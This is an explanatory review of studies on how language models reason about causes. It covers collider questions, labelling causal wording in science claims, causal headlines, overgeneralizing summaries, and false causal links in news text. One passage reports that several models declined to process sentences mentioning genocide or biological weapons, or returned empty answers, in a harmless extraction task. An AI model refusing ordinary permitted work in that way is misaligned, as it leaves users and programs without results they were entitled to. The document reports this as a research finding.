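These models are now old, and people rarely use such high temperatures.

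### Two causes of one effect

The most extensive comparison of people and models concerns colliders. In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Pro questions that 48 undergraduates had answered in an earlier experiment. In one story, high urbanization and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility. Participants learned the state of one or two of these variables and rated the probability of another from 0 to 100.

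The structure limits the answers even when no probabilities are stated. Suppose each cause is present in half of all societies and produces high mobility with probability 0.8, and background factors produce it with probability 0.1. By the noisy-OR rule, the probability of high mobility is 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.82 with one cause present and 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 ≈ 0.96 with both.

Suppose we learn that mobility is high and urbanization is low. Something else must have produced the mobility, and low interest in religion is the best candidate. The probability that interest is low is 0.82 ÷ (0.82 + 0.10) = 89%. If urbanization is high instead, it already accounts for the mobility, and the probability of low interest in religion falls to 0.96 ÷ (0.96 + 0.82) = 54%. This drop of 35 percentage points is called explaining away.

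When nothing is known about mobility, urbanization should not affect the rating for religion, because the two causes are independent. The right answer is 50 whether urbanization is high or low. Dettki and colleagues call a departure from this a Markov violation.

Here are the ideal ratings under these assumptions, and under others in which the causes are weaker (50%) and the background is stronger (40%):

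| Probability of | Strong causes | Weak causes |
|---|---|---|
| the effect, with both causes | 96 | 85 |
| the effect, with one cause | 82 | 70 |
| the effect, with neither cause | 10 | 40 |
| one cause, if the other is present | 50 | 50 |
| one cause, if the other is absent | 50 | 50 |
| one cause, if the effect is present and the other cause is absent | 89 | 64 |
| one cause, if the effect and the other cause are both present | 54 | 55 |

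GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus explained away more than the students did. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro instead rated one cause as more likely when the other was present, even though the other already accounted for the effect. They also violated independence more than the students did, while Claude 3 Opus violated it least.

### Fitting a noisy-OR model to the ratings

The 2026 study by Dettki and colleagues extended the comparison to more than 20 language models and fitted a noisy-OR model to each one's ratings. The fit starts with a guess at four numbers: the strength of each cause, the background rate, and how common the causes are. A program calculates the ideal answers to all eleven questions from these numbers, as in the table, and compares them with the language model's ratings. It then adjusts the numbers to minimize the sum of the squared differences.

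The noisy-OR model has four adjustable numbers, so some agreement with the ratings on eleven questions is inevitable. The researchers therefore also fitted the model to ten of the questions, predicted the rating for the eleventh, and repeated this for each question. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average rating. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025), a short paper on the same experiment, reports an R² of 0.937 for the students' ratings, 0.99 for Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and 0.277 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's, the lowest.

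A high score means that a single set of beliefs about the causes could have produced nearly all the answers, which is good evidence of coherence but not of accuracy. A low score is more ambiguous, because noisy-OR assumes that the causes act independently. A model that treated them as working only in combination could be perfectly coherent and still fit badly.

Models with strong explaining away and no Markov violations had fitted causal strengths of 0.75 to 0.99 and background rates of at most 0.1. They treated "high urbanization causes high social mobility" as a rule with few exceptions, and high mobility as rare without one of the stated causes. Most models applied the stated causes more strictly than the students, who gave more weight to causes that the story didn't mention.

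The students' ratings fell by only about 9 points where explaining away called for a drop. Of the 30 models and settings in Dettki's paper, 27 explained away, 24 of them more than the students. The models weren't necessarily more rational, because 9 points is also the right drop for weak causes in the table (from 64 to 55). Students who expected weak causes and a strong background could therefore have been right. But this can't fully explain their ratings, since the average strengths that Dettki, Lake and colleagues fitted to them, using a slightly different formula, imply a drop of about 18 points. The students also violated independence, which no choice of strengths can justify, whereas only eight of the models did so when they answered without reasoning first.

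The response format may have exaggerated the contrast. The students used a slider that started at 50, which could have kept their ratings near the middle and made every difference smaller, while the models typed a number. The prompts also didn't specify whether to consider unmentioned causes, so the students may have imagined a real society while the models treated the story as complete. If so, the models' strict answers suit a textbook exercise better than a policy decision, where unmentioned causes are almost always present.

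### Abstract names, irrelevant text and reasoning

Dettki and colleagues replaced the variables with random strings, such as "u8jzPde0Ig", to find out whether the models relied on familiar subjects. They also inserted irrelevant text, either placeholder Latin or sentences from another story, and tested each version with and without chain of thought.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers hardly changed under any of these conditions. Many other models did worse with irrelevant text, especially when it was combined with abstract names. The noisy-OR model fitted their answers less well, and they explained away less and violated independence more often. Chain of thought largely restored their explaining away, and it helped most where the direct answers were poor. For instance, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's correlation with the students' ratings rose by about 0.5, to 0.845, near the ceiling for all models. But chain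 of thought slightly reduced explaining away in GPT-4o and o3-mini, which were already good at it.

There are no human ratings for the abstract or cluttered versions, so it's unclear whether people would have handled them better. The four-model study suggests that people rely less on the subject matter than models do. In the fits to the students' ratings, the two causes in each story were almost equally strong, but in the fits to the models' ratings their strengths clearly differed, probably because the models used background knowledge of economics, weather and society.

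### Strict rules and imaginary effects

Models can apply causal rules more strictly than people and still report an effect where the data show none, because the two experiments require different skills. The collider prompts state that the causes produce the effect, so the model only has to work out what follows. In the drug test, the model has to judge from the data whether there is any effect.

Strict rule-following could even contribute to the illusion. The medical prompts for unfamiliar drugs state that the medicine can "potentially" resolve the crisis immediately. A model that tends to accept stated causes might take this as a fact about the drug and give the patient records too little weight. Nobody has tested this, but removing the sentence would be an easy test.

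The form of the data is another likely reason. In the drug test, a model had to sort up to 100 patients into four groups and compare two rates without writing anything down, whereas Zhu and Griffiths gave GPT-4 the totals. Its ratings followed them fairly well. They also asked GPT-4 to answer with a count of fragments, which has a clearer meaning than "quite effective".

A general tendency to avoid the ends of the scale seems a less likely explanation, because GPT-4o often answered 0 in the collider experiment when the effect was absent. GPT-4o mini is a smaller model, though, and may behave differently.

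The models' age also matters. All three models in the drug test date from 2024, and the older models in the collider experiments also did badly. Current models that reason before answering would probably count correctly. It is less certain that they would then give a low rating, because GPT-5.2 judged the connections in ambiguous events to be stronger than people did.

No one seems to have published a rerun of the drug test with treatments that work, on these or newer models. A good rerun would ask the same models and a group of people to rate drugs with negative, zero and positive ΔP, present the patients both as shuffled lists and as totals, and allow "cannot tell" as an answer. The slope of the ratings against ΔP would show how far they follow the evidence, and the ratings at zero ΔP would show how much they overstate it.

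## Can models tell how strongly a text claims a cause?

Labelling how firmly a sentence claims that a drug works requires judging only the wording, whereas rating the drug from patient records requires judging the drug itself. The firmness of a claim can differ widely from the strength of the cause it describes. "Eating nuts reduces heart attacks by 1%" is a firm claim about a weak cause, while "eating nuts may halve the risk of a heart attack" is a cautious claim about a strong one.

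Researchers who study science news often use four labels for the wording. Here is how one invented finding could appear under each:

| Label | Wording |
|---|---|
| No relationship | The study recorded nut consumption and heart attacks in 5,000 adults. |
| Correlational | Eating nuts was associated with fewer heart attacks. |
| Conditional causal | Eating nuts may reduce the risk of a heart attack. |
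| Direct causal | Eating nuts reduces the risk of a heart attack. |

The conditional label mixes causality with certainty, because "may reduce" is more causal than "was associated with" but also less certain. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) therefore labels the two separately. In one of its examples, a study found a correlation between fathers' conversations about weight and unhealthy dieting among adolescents. A report for the public turned this into a claim that talking to kids about their weight could cause eating disorders, which is more causal but less certain.

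### ChatGPT and hedged claims

Kim, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Understand Causal Language in Science Claims?*, tested an early ChatGPT model, gpt-3.5-turbo, on the four labels. They had 3,061 conclusion sentences from medical papers and 2,076 sentences from health-related press releases, all with labels from human annotators. Their measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (how often the model is right when it uses a label) with recall (how many of the sentences that deserve the label get it):

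F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On a sample of 200 sentences from papers, 50 for each of the four labels, ChatGPT's macro F1 (the F1 score averaged over the labels) was 0.486. BioBERT, a much smaller model that earlier researchers had trained on labelled sentences from the same collection, had reached 0.881.

ChatGPT recognized only 6 of the 50 hedged claims and labelled 38 of them correlational, partly because the label for hedged claims, "conditional causal", was misleading. When Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT what a conditional causal relationship was, it described a cause that works only under certain conditions, such as a drug whose effect depends on the patient's age. After they renamed the label "possible direct causal", ChatGPT recognized 37 of the 50 (recall 0.74). But it used the new label 78 times in all, including for 19 of the 50 direct claims, so its precision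 was only 0.47 and F1 for hedged claims was 0.58. Macro F1 rose to 0.631.

BioBERT had an advantage in the comparison because it had learned the annotators' conventions from thousands of examples, while ChatGPT was given none. People have trouble with hedges too. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which ordinary readers struggled to distinguish "might cause" from "associated with".

The researchers tested chain of thought without the hedged claims. An instruction to answer step by step raised macro F1 from 0.743 to 0.772, but the more familiar "Let's think step by step" lowered it to 0.732. Even with the better instruction, only 42% of the answers contained any reasoning. When the prompt also began with definitions of the labels, 85% did, but macro F1 fell to 0.684. It's therefore hard to attribute the small gain to the reasoning itself. On the full datasets, the best prompt scored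 about 0.70 on papers and 0.63 on press releases.

### Has the gap closed?

No one seems to have published scores on these four labels for a model from 2025 or 2026. In *Who is more likely to make causal claims in observational studies?*, Wang and Yu (2026) still used BioBERT to label the conclusions of medical abstracts, with a macro F1 of 0.89. They write that BioBERT outperforms the ChatGPT models, but the tests they cite date from 2023 and 2024. They also merged hedged claims with correlational ones, which removes the distinction that ChatGPT handled worst.

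That distinction is hard for trained classifiers as well. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) reports on classifiers that detect exaggeration by comparing a press release with the paper's abstract. They failed most often when one text made a direct causal claim and the other a hedged one, and did best when both claims were correlational. In the study by Wührl and colleagues, trained models beat large language models given a few examples, but the best macro F1 for causality was only 0.58. Agreement among the human annotators was low (average kappa 0.21), so a high score against their labels is hard for any model to reach.

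Newer models are clearly better at the easier task of judging whether a sentence claims a cause at all. In *Causally fooled in the name of being honest?* (García Corral, Béchara and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5 was right on 62% of 527 sentences from United Nations debates, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o on 83%. *Challenges and Opportunities in Causality Analysis Using Large Language Models* (Zadrozny, 2025) found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could analyse causal claims in a text and also explain and criticize such analyses.

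The best evidence about a 2026 model is a by-product of *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, in which Claude Opus 4.7 graded responses from 0 to 3 on how cautious they were about causation. The study's author graded 50 of the responses without seeing Claude's grades. The two agreed on 90%, with a kappa of 0.79, and never differed by more than one point. This is a narrow test, because all 50 responses came from a single model and a single type of prompt. Even so, it is unlikely that current models still miss most hedged claims, as ChatGPT did in 2023.

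### Claims that the model disputes

A model can also fail to report what a text claims because the claim is false. García Corral and colleagues asked the small model Gemma 7B whether the sentence "I couldn't land in Tokyo because Godzilla took over the runway" was causal. It answered no, on the grounds that Godzilla does not exist, even though the sentence presents Godzilla as the cause. Fact-checkers collecting false causal claims need a model that can extract a claim without endorsing or correcting it.

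The main experiment asked nine models to decide whether a sentence was causal and, if so, to copy out the cause and the effect. Besides the UN debates, it used 50 sentences from news that expert organizations had flagged as fake, and 50 about events after the models' training data ended. The table shows how often each model was right about whether the sentence was causal:

| Model | UN debates | Fake news | Recent events |
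|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62% | 46% | 62% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 76% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 78% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 48% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 62% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 60% | 76% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 73% | 58% | 80% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 54% | 62% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76% | 74% | 59% |

(The paper prints 0.06 for Llama 3.1 405B on fake news, but the difference it lists next to that number implies 0.60.)

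The recent events are a better comparison for the fake news than the debates, because both sets come from online news and have simpler sentences. Six of the nine models scored lower on the fake news than on the recent events. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did not, so the false claims probably don't explain much of why these three scored lower on the fake news than on the debates. Each set has only 50 sentences, so differences of less than about ten points could easily be chance.

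García Corral and colleagues emphasize F1, and Llama 3.1 405B's F1 was 40 points lower on the fake news than on the debates. Much of that drop may come from how they averaged scores across labels. Causal and non-causal sentences were equally common in the debates, so a model's average recall should match its accuracy. But Gemma 2 9B had an average recall of 0.49 and an accuracy of 0.73. The ratio is almost exactly two-thirds, as expected if invalid answers were counted as a third label with a recall of zero. A single invalid answer would then lower a model's average by a third. This may also be why Gemma 2 27B's F1 appeared to rise by 18 points on the fake news although its accuracy fell.

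Some models did avoid certain subjects. Llama 3.1 405B and both Gemma 2 models did not complete the task for sentences that mentioned genocide, and Gemma 2 27B also did not complete it for a sentence about biological weapons. Other responses extracted the claim correctly and added a warning that it was false or a conspiracy theory. This is good for a human reader, but a program that expects only the cause and effect may not be able to process the response. GPT-4 and GPT-4o returned empty answers for the same two false claims, even though both sentences contained an explicit causal connector. A user could not tell such an answer from a judgment that the sentence makes no causal claim.

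### Headlines from spurious correlations

A model that recognizes a cautious claim may not write one. In *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2024) gave three models 100 abstracts from a website that collects meaningless correlations, such as one between UFO sightings in Utah and US patents. They told the models to act as a journalist and write a catchy headline that upheld "journalistic honesty". The researchers then labelled the headlines themselves. "Balloon Boy Meme Blows Up Fiji's Wind Power", for instance, is a direct causal claim.

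In a larger run with 1,000 abstracts, Carro and colleagues also cast the model as a senior researcher writing for a university website. These are the shares of headlines that made a causal claim, whether hedged or direct:

| Model | As a journalist | As a researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 28.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35.4% | 30.1% |

Carro and colleagues compare these rates with an earlier finding that 22% of press releases written by people exaggerated correlations into causes. The comparison is loose, because real press releases describe links that might exist, while these abstracts describe implausible ones, such as a link between a meme and wind power. The abstracts were also often written as jokes. One describes a "shockingly electrifying relationship" between Will Smith films and electricity in Kosovo. A model that exaggerated such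 a link may have been continuing the joke rather than mistaking a correlation for a cause.

Some abstracts used causal language, so a causal headline could be faithful to its source. With the journalist prompt, 71.7% of Claude's headlines were correlational when the abstract used causal language, and 84.1% were when it did not. GPT-4o mini, by contrast, wrote causal headlines slightly more often for abstracts stating that correlation does not imply causation than for abstracts with causal language.

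In the 100-abstract study's second prompt, the user mistakenly believed that the experiment had found a causal relationship. All three models wrote causal headlines more often with this prompt. The increase was largest for GPT-4o mini, at 17% (presumably percentage points). Claude's rate with the false belief was still lower than the other models' rates without it. A journalist who misunderstands a study may therefore get a headline that repeats the mistake.

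### Broader claims and more causal claims

A summary can also overstate a finding without making it more causal. The nut study could change in two separate ways:

| | About the participants | About people in general |
|---|---|---|
| **Correlational** | Participants who ate nuts had fewer heart attacks. | People who eat nuts have fewer heart attacks. |
| **Causal** | Eating nuts reduced heart attacks among the participants. | Eating nuts reduces heart attacks. |

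Moving from left to right is overgeneralization, and moving from top to bottom is causal exaggeration.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured overgeneralization in 4,900 summaries by ten models. They counted a conclusion as generalized if it dropped a limit on whom it covered, used the present tense for a result, or recommended an action. The standard was the original text, not the truth. Here are the shares of generalized conclusions for 100 medical abstracts:

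| Text | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made three of these four models less faithful. In a separate comparison on 100 full articles, the odds of a generalized conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in medical experts' summaries.

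Only some of the cases counted in these percentages exaggerate causation. One abstract reported that bariatric surgery "was associated" with fewer cancers, and DeepSeek's summary changed this to "is associated", which is broader but no more causal. Another abstract reported that each healthy factor "was associated with an incrementally lower risk" of diabetes, and GPT-4o wrote that each healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". Peters and Chin-Yee list this as a change of tense, but it also turns a correlation into a causal claim.

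Human reporters seem to overgeneralize more often than they exaggerate causes. Wührl and colleagues found that 42.5% of news reports were more general than the paper, while 14.2% turned a correlation, or a statement that there was no relation, into a causal claim. Agreement among the annotators was low, so some of these changes may be labelling errors.

The closest evidence on 2026 models concerns the advice they give. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* tested GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on six business scenarios, and counted a response as cautious if it named a specific alternative explanation, such as confounding. When the scenarios were in academic form, 92% to 100% of each model's responses were cautious, compared with 7% to 18% in practical form. Of the 35 cautious practical responses, 34 came from the one scenario in which the manager asked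 how to judge the matter. In the other five, the manager wanted a recommendation or help explaining one, and only 1 of 200 responses was cautious. When the user then asked the model to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships", 73% to 100% of responses were cautious. The models could evidently identify the problem, but a manager who hasn't thought of it is unlikely to ask them to look for it.

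### Correct labels for false claims

The label describes the author's wording, so a perfect labeller would mark the Balloon Boy headline as direct causal and "smoking is associated with lung cancer" as correlational, even though only the second involves a real cause.

Wang and Yu examined 91,933 abstracts of observational studies, in which researchers do not assign the treatments, and found direct causal claims in the conclusions of 31.7%. The wording partly followed the evidence. For example, causal claims were less common in cross-sectional studies, which measure everything at one time and so give weak evidence about causes. But the wording also varied with the authors. Compared with a reference group made up mostly of international teams, the odds of a causal claim were about 30% lower for authors in New Zealand and 42% higher for authors in Pakistan. Less experienced authors and smaller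 teams also made causal claims more often. These differences remained after Wang and Yu adjusted for the topic, the journal and the type of study.

Judging whether a causal claim is true is a separate task, and models can do badly at it even when the wording is clear. In *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (2026), most models accepted every true hypothesis, but the models rejected only 17% to 50% of the false ones. The references they cited were often unreliable, and hardly any of the abstracts they supplied were real.

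## How often do models assert causal links that are not there?

A news report can mention dozens of events, but most pairs of them have no causal link. Event causality identification is the task of deciding whether a text states or implies that one event caused another. The text may contain no causal wording, so a model has to combine the text with background knowledge about the world. If a program builds a causal graph from the model's answers, each pair wrongly labeled as causal adds a false link to the graph.

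### The earthquake sentence

Several papers explain the task with news reports of an earthquake in southern Iran. *Is ChatGPT a Good Causal Reasoner?* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2023) uses a sentence in which the earthquake kills at least 10 people and injures many others. A single word stands for each event, and the model has to say whether two events are causally related. The correct answer for "injuring" and "earthquake" is yes. Another sentence mentions the quake "which struck on Sunday". The answer for "struck" and "quake" is no, because both words describe the same event. The earthquake caused both the "killing" and the "injuring", but neither of those caused the other.

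Some pairs are harder to judge. In Zhao and Yan's version, the earthquake flattened seven villages and killed 10 people. Falling buildings probably killed some of them, but readers have to infer that.

A program compares each yes-or-no answer with the human annotators' label for the pair. A yes for an unrelated pair is a false link, and a no for a causal pair is a missed link. Recall is the share of causal pairs that get a yes, and precision is the share of yes answers that are right.

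### ChatGPT's false links

Gao and colleagues were the first to report that ChatGPT finds too many causes in texts. They tested four OpenAI models on news articles from EventStoryLine and Causal-TimeBank and on Wikipedia text from MAVEN-ERE. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for causal pairs, then for unrelated pairs. BERT, a much smaller model, had learned the task from labelled examples.

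| Model | EventStoryLine | Causal-TimeBank | MAVEN-ERE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 59.5 / 83.6 | 46.4 / 87.8 | 75.7 / 86.9 |
| text-davinci-002 | 80.0 / 43.1 | 75.2 / 41.9 | 92.9 / 21.2 |
| text-davinci-003 | 74.4 / 67.7 | 64.4 / 71.9 | 75.1 / 53.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80.2 / 54.4 | 82.6 / 55.0 | 85.8 / 28.5 |
| GPT-4 | 94.7 / 41.4 | 97.4 / 39.1 | 92.4 / 33.9 |

GPT-4 recognized almost all the real links, but it also asserted a link in 59% to 66% of the unrelated pairs. Because unrelated pairs are common, most of its yes answers were wrong. In Causal-TimeBank, only about 39 of every 1,000 pairs are causal. At these rates, GPT-4 would find 38 of them and assert 585 false links, a precision of 6%.

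*SERE* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both models had recall above 80% on all three datasets, but their precision never exceeded 29%.

GPT-4 was much better at choosing between two possible causes than at rejecting a false one. In a multiple-choice test of everyday causes, one question is why a man fell unconscious, and the options are that an assailant struck his head or took his wallet. GPT-4 chose correctly in 98.1% of the questions, but when Gao and colleagues asked about each option separately, it also accepted 61.5% of the wrong ones as causes.

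They also examined 100 wrong answers from each of three models. GPT-4's most common error, in 45% of its wrong answers, was to invent a condition that the sentence did not support. One sentence describes a man who walked into his former office with a shotgun, shot three people and fled. The model reasoned that people flee from intimidating situations, that walking into the office was the intimidating situation, and that "walked" and "fleeing" were therefore causally related.

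### Why models might see too many causes

Gao and colleagues suggest that models assert false causal links mainly because of how people write. Texts often mark causes with phrases such as "lead to" and "therefore" but rarely state that two events are unrelated, so training data contain many examples of causal links and few of their absence.

They also suspect reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's preferences between answers. When they trained the small model FLAN-T5-Large on a public dataset of such preferences, its share of false links on EventStoryLine rose from 81.4% to 98.5%. In the dataset's preferred answers, "yes" was about twice as common as "no".

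The OpenAI models don't fit this explanation well. According to Gao and colleagues, text-davinci-003 is text-davinci-002 after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Yet it asserted fewer false links than text-davinci-002 on all three datasets, and the rate on EventStoryLine fell from 57% to 32%. The effect of this training may depend on which answers it rewards.

A general tendency to answer yes can't be the whole explanation either. On pairs of short statements from e-CARE, text-davinci-002, which reported too many causes in news articles, answered yes to only 18.5% of the causal pairs and 4.8% of the unrelated ones.

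### What the Causal Hallucination Rate measures

The Causal Hallucination Rate of Zhao and Yan, accuracy on causal pairs minus accuracy on unrelated pairs, is 94.7 − 41.4 = 53.3 for GPT-4 on EventStoryLine. A negative rate means that the model is more accurate on unrelated pairs, as BERT is with 59.5 − 83.6 = −24.1. Here are the rates for four imaginary models, along with their mean accuracy, which is the average of the two accuracies:

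| Model | Causal pairs | Unrelated pairs | Rate | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says yes | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Always says no | 0 | 100 | −100 | 50 |
| Is right half the time on both | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Is always right | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

A perfect model has the same rate as a coin toss, so the rate is best read together with the mean accuracy. The two numbers give the share of unrelated pairs in which the model asserts a link:

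share of false links = 100 − mean accuracy + (rate ÷ 2)

The rate also depends heavily on the wording of the question, so it describes a model and a prompt together. For text-davinci-003 on EventStoryLine, the figures from Gao and colleagues give a rate of 6.7 with the standard question, 9.2 with "in order to", 41.8 with "lead to" and 97.7 with a counterfactual question. Asking for a "one-step" causal relationship lowers it to −47.3.

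### Training a small model to say no

Zhao and Yan wanted to reduce false links in very small models, which are cheap to run. They tested Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and trained them in four steps:

1. A large model, Qwen3-235B, wrote two worked examples, one for a causal pair and one for an unrelated pair.
2. Llama 3.1 8B followed these examples and wrote out reasoning for thousands of other pairs. Zhao and Yan kept only reasoning that led to the right answer.
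3. The small model rewrote the reasoning in its own words.
4. The small model trained on the rewritten reasoning.

They trained on some EventStoryLine topics and tested on others. To see whether the improvement carried over, they also tested the models on the other two datasets and on pairs whose events occur in different sentences. These are the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B:

| Test | Rate before | Rate after | Mean accuracy before | Mean accuracy after |
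|---|---|---|---|---|
| EventStoryLine | 83.54 | 6.26 | 52.97 | 66.00 |
| Causal-TimeBank | 84.55 | 11.37 | 51.53 | 66.79 |
| MAVEN-ERE | 84.69 | 11.13 | 52.50 | 64.92 |
| EventStoryLine, different sentences | 54.52 | 1.41 | 59.76 | 69.85 |

Llama 3.2 1B improved similarly. Its rate on EventStoryLine fell from 76.43 to 9.14, and its mean accuracy rose from 55.58 to 63.44.

After training, the bias in the Qwen model almost disappeared, but many errors remained. On EventStoryLine, the model asserted a link in 37% of unrelated pairs, down from 89%, but missed 31% of the real links, up from 5%. On Causal-TimeBank, its accuracies imply about 13 false links for every true one, down from about 24.

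Zhao and Yan report higher rates for larger models that had no such training: 43.43 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 53.30 for GPT-4, 60.27 for Qwen3-30B and 60.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4's mean accuracy is still slightly higher than the trained model's, at 68.05 against 66.00, when calculated from its two accuracies in the 2023 study. Zhao and Yan give GPT-4's mean as 51.40, but this matches its overall accuracy in that study, which gives unrelated pairs more weight because there are more of them.

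Zhao and Yan attribute much of the improvement to longer reasoning. In a preliminary test on a single split of the data, Qwen2.5-1.5B's rate was 59.79 after training on reasoning that averaged 242 tokens, 34.68 with 317 tokens and 30.60 with 482. But Qwen2.5-7B wrote the shortest set and Llama 3.1 8B wrote the other two, so the largest drop came with a change in both the length of the reasoning and the model that wrote it. Between the two sets written by Llama, the rate fell by only about four points.

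The rewriting step mattered for accuracy. Training without it still lowered Llama 3.2 1B's rate of false causal links from 76.43 to 17.13, but the model's mean accuracy stayed at about 55.5 because it missed more real links.

### Models that miss real links

Not every model is biased towards yes. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Causal Bias in LLMs via Potential Outcomes Framework*, tested models on whole news articles from EventStoryLine, with equal numbers of causal and unrelated pairs. They compared articles of different lengths while keeping the number of events and the distance between them similar. The table shows accuracy on causal pairs minus accuracy on unrelated pairs, as in the Causal Hallucination Rate:

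| Model | Under 300 words | 300 to 600 | 600 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | −49.3 | −23.2 | −12.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | −41.5 | −5.7 | +8.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −8.0 | +8.0 | +29.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +4.2 | +20.3 | +46.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | +35.6 | +41.8 | +44.7 |

Every model gave relatively more yes answers in longer articles, but more events had the opposite effect. For example, Qwen2.5 14B's rate was −1.0 in articles with fewer than 20 events and −60.7 in those with 40 to 60. A strongly biased model can therefore look balanced if it is tested on only one kind of text.

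Qwen2.5 14B often replied that the context was limited and needed further confirmation, then answered no. Zhao, Li and colleagues conclude that the model lacks causal knowledge, because people could judge the same pairs from the same text. The survey by Zhao and colleagues suggests instead that later training may have made the model cautious. The last row of the table favours this explanation. Training on DeepSeek-R1's output moved the rate for short articles from −49.3 to +35.6, while accuracy fell from 64.3% to 58.2%. If the model had mainly gained knowledge, its accuracy should have risen.

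The newest models in these studies date from 2025, and according to the survey, most evaluations cover only GPT models or a few others. It's unclear how often current frontier models assert false links in this task. In the experiment on illusory patterns, GPT-5.2 gave ambiguous connections high ratings, which suggests that the tendency has not disappeared.

### Prompts that trade one error for another

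Asking a model to reason step by step doesn't reliably help. It moved GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate for short articles from +4.2 to −46.5, so the model missed many more links. *Zero-Shot Event Causality Identification via Multi-source Evidence Fuzzy Aggregation* (Zeng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite effect for DeepSeek-V3 on EventStoryLine sentences. Recall rose from 62.3% to 90.8%, and precision fell slightly, from 36.6% to 34.5%.

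Solved examples in the prompt can also make a model assert more or fewer false links. Gao and colleagues gave text-davinci-003 two causal and four unrelated examples, and its share of false links on EventStoryLine rose from 32% to 82%. Hao and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini one causal and one unrelated example for each question, chosen for their similar sentence structure. Its precision rose from 28.4% to 48.3%, but its recall fell from 82.9% to 51.5%, so it missed almost half of the real links.

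Another method, from Zeng and colleagues, replaces the direct question of whether one event caused another with three separate questions: whether the first event came earlier, whether the second needed it, and whether it was enough to bring the second about. A formula then combines the answers. With this method, DeepSeek-V3's precision on EventStoryLine sentences rose from 36.6% to 47.1%, and its recall rose from 62.3% to 74.7%.

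Zhao, Li and colleagues ask GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen2.5 14B whether the later event happens given the earlier one, and whether it would still have happened without the earlier one. They take five answers to each question from each model, then subtract the share of yes answers to the second question from the share for the first, much as in ΔP. They count any positive difference as a causal link. Across the three article lengths, the average size of the bias was 11.6 points, compared with 28.7 for a simple vote between the same two models. Accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 69.1% for the vote.

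### Accepting both directions

A model that says yes too easily may accept a link in both directions. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Document-level Causal Relation Extraction with Knowledge-guided Binary Question Answering*, call this inconsistency and measure it as follows:

inconsistency = pairs with a yes in both directions ÷ pairs with a yes in at least one direction

Suppose a model accepts only one direction for 30 pairs, both directions for 20, and neither for 50. Its inconsistency is the share of pairs with at least one accepted direction for which it accepts both, or 20/(30 + 20) = 40%. A model that always answers yes has an inconsistency of 100%.

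Two particular events can't cause each other, although general causes can run in both directions, as with warming and melting ice. If an earthquake caused a building to collapse, the collapse didn't cause that earthquake. When a model says yes to both directions, at least one of its answers is therefore false, and a program can detect this without knowing the right answer. The measure can't detect a model that consistently reverses cause and effect, since such a model would score zero.

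GPT-3.5's inconsistency was high. It recognized 76.3% of the causal pairs in the MECI dataset, but only 48.7% when it also had to identify which event was the cause. Flan-T5-Large had an inconsistency of 1.0 (presumably a percentage) after training on labelled pairs with added information about who and what took part in each event.

Zeng and colleagues used the same idea as a filter. With their simplest prompt, they counted a link only if the model's answers in both orders agreed on its direction. GPT-4o mini's precision on Causal-TimeBank was 15.4% with this filter, compared with 5.4% in the study by Hao and colleagues, which didn't use one. Recall was about the same, at 77.8% with the filter and 80.5% without it. The prompts and samples also differed, so the filter may not account for the whole improvement.

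### Are the labels right?

In these tests, a causal link counts as false when the model answers yes and the annotators marked no, but annotators can leave out causes that a text only implies. Zeng and colleagues describe Causal-TimeBank as mainly covering explicit causes and EventStoryLine as including more implicit ones. EventStoryLine has about seven times as many causal pairs per event as Causal-TimeBank.

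Missing labels could explain most of the difference in GPT-4's precision between Causal-TimeBank and EventStoryLine, but only about a quarter of the links counted as false on Causal-TimeBank. For a rough calculation, suppose that 18% of the pairs in Causal-TimeBank are causal, about the same as in EventStoryLine, instead of the 4% labeled causal. Then 141 of every 1,000 pairs would be causal but unlabeled. If GPT-4 classified all of these as causal, its true precision would be 29% instead of 6%, close to its 27% on EventStoryLine. But it would still have asserted a link in 54% of the pairs that have none.

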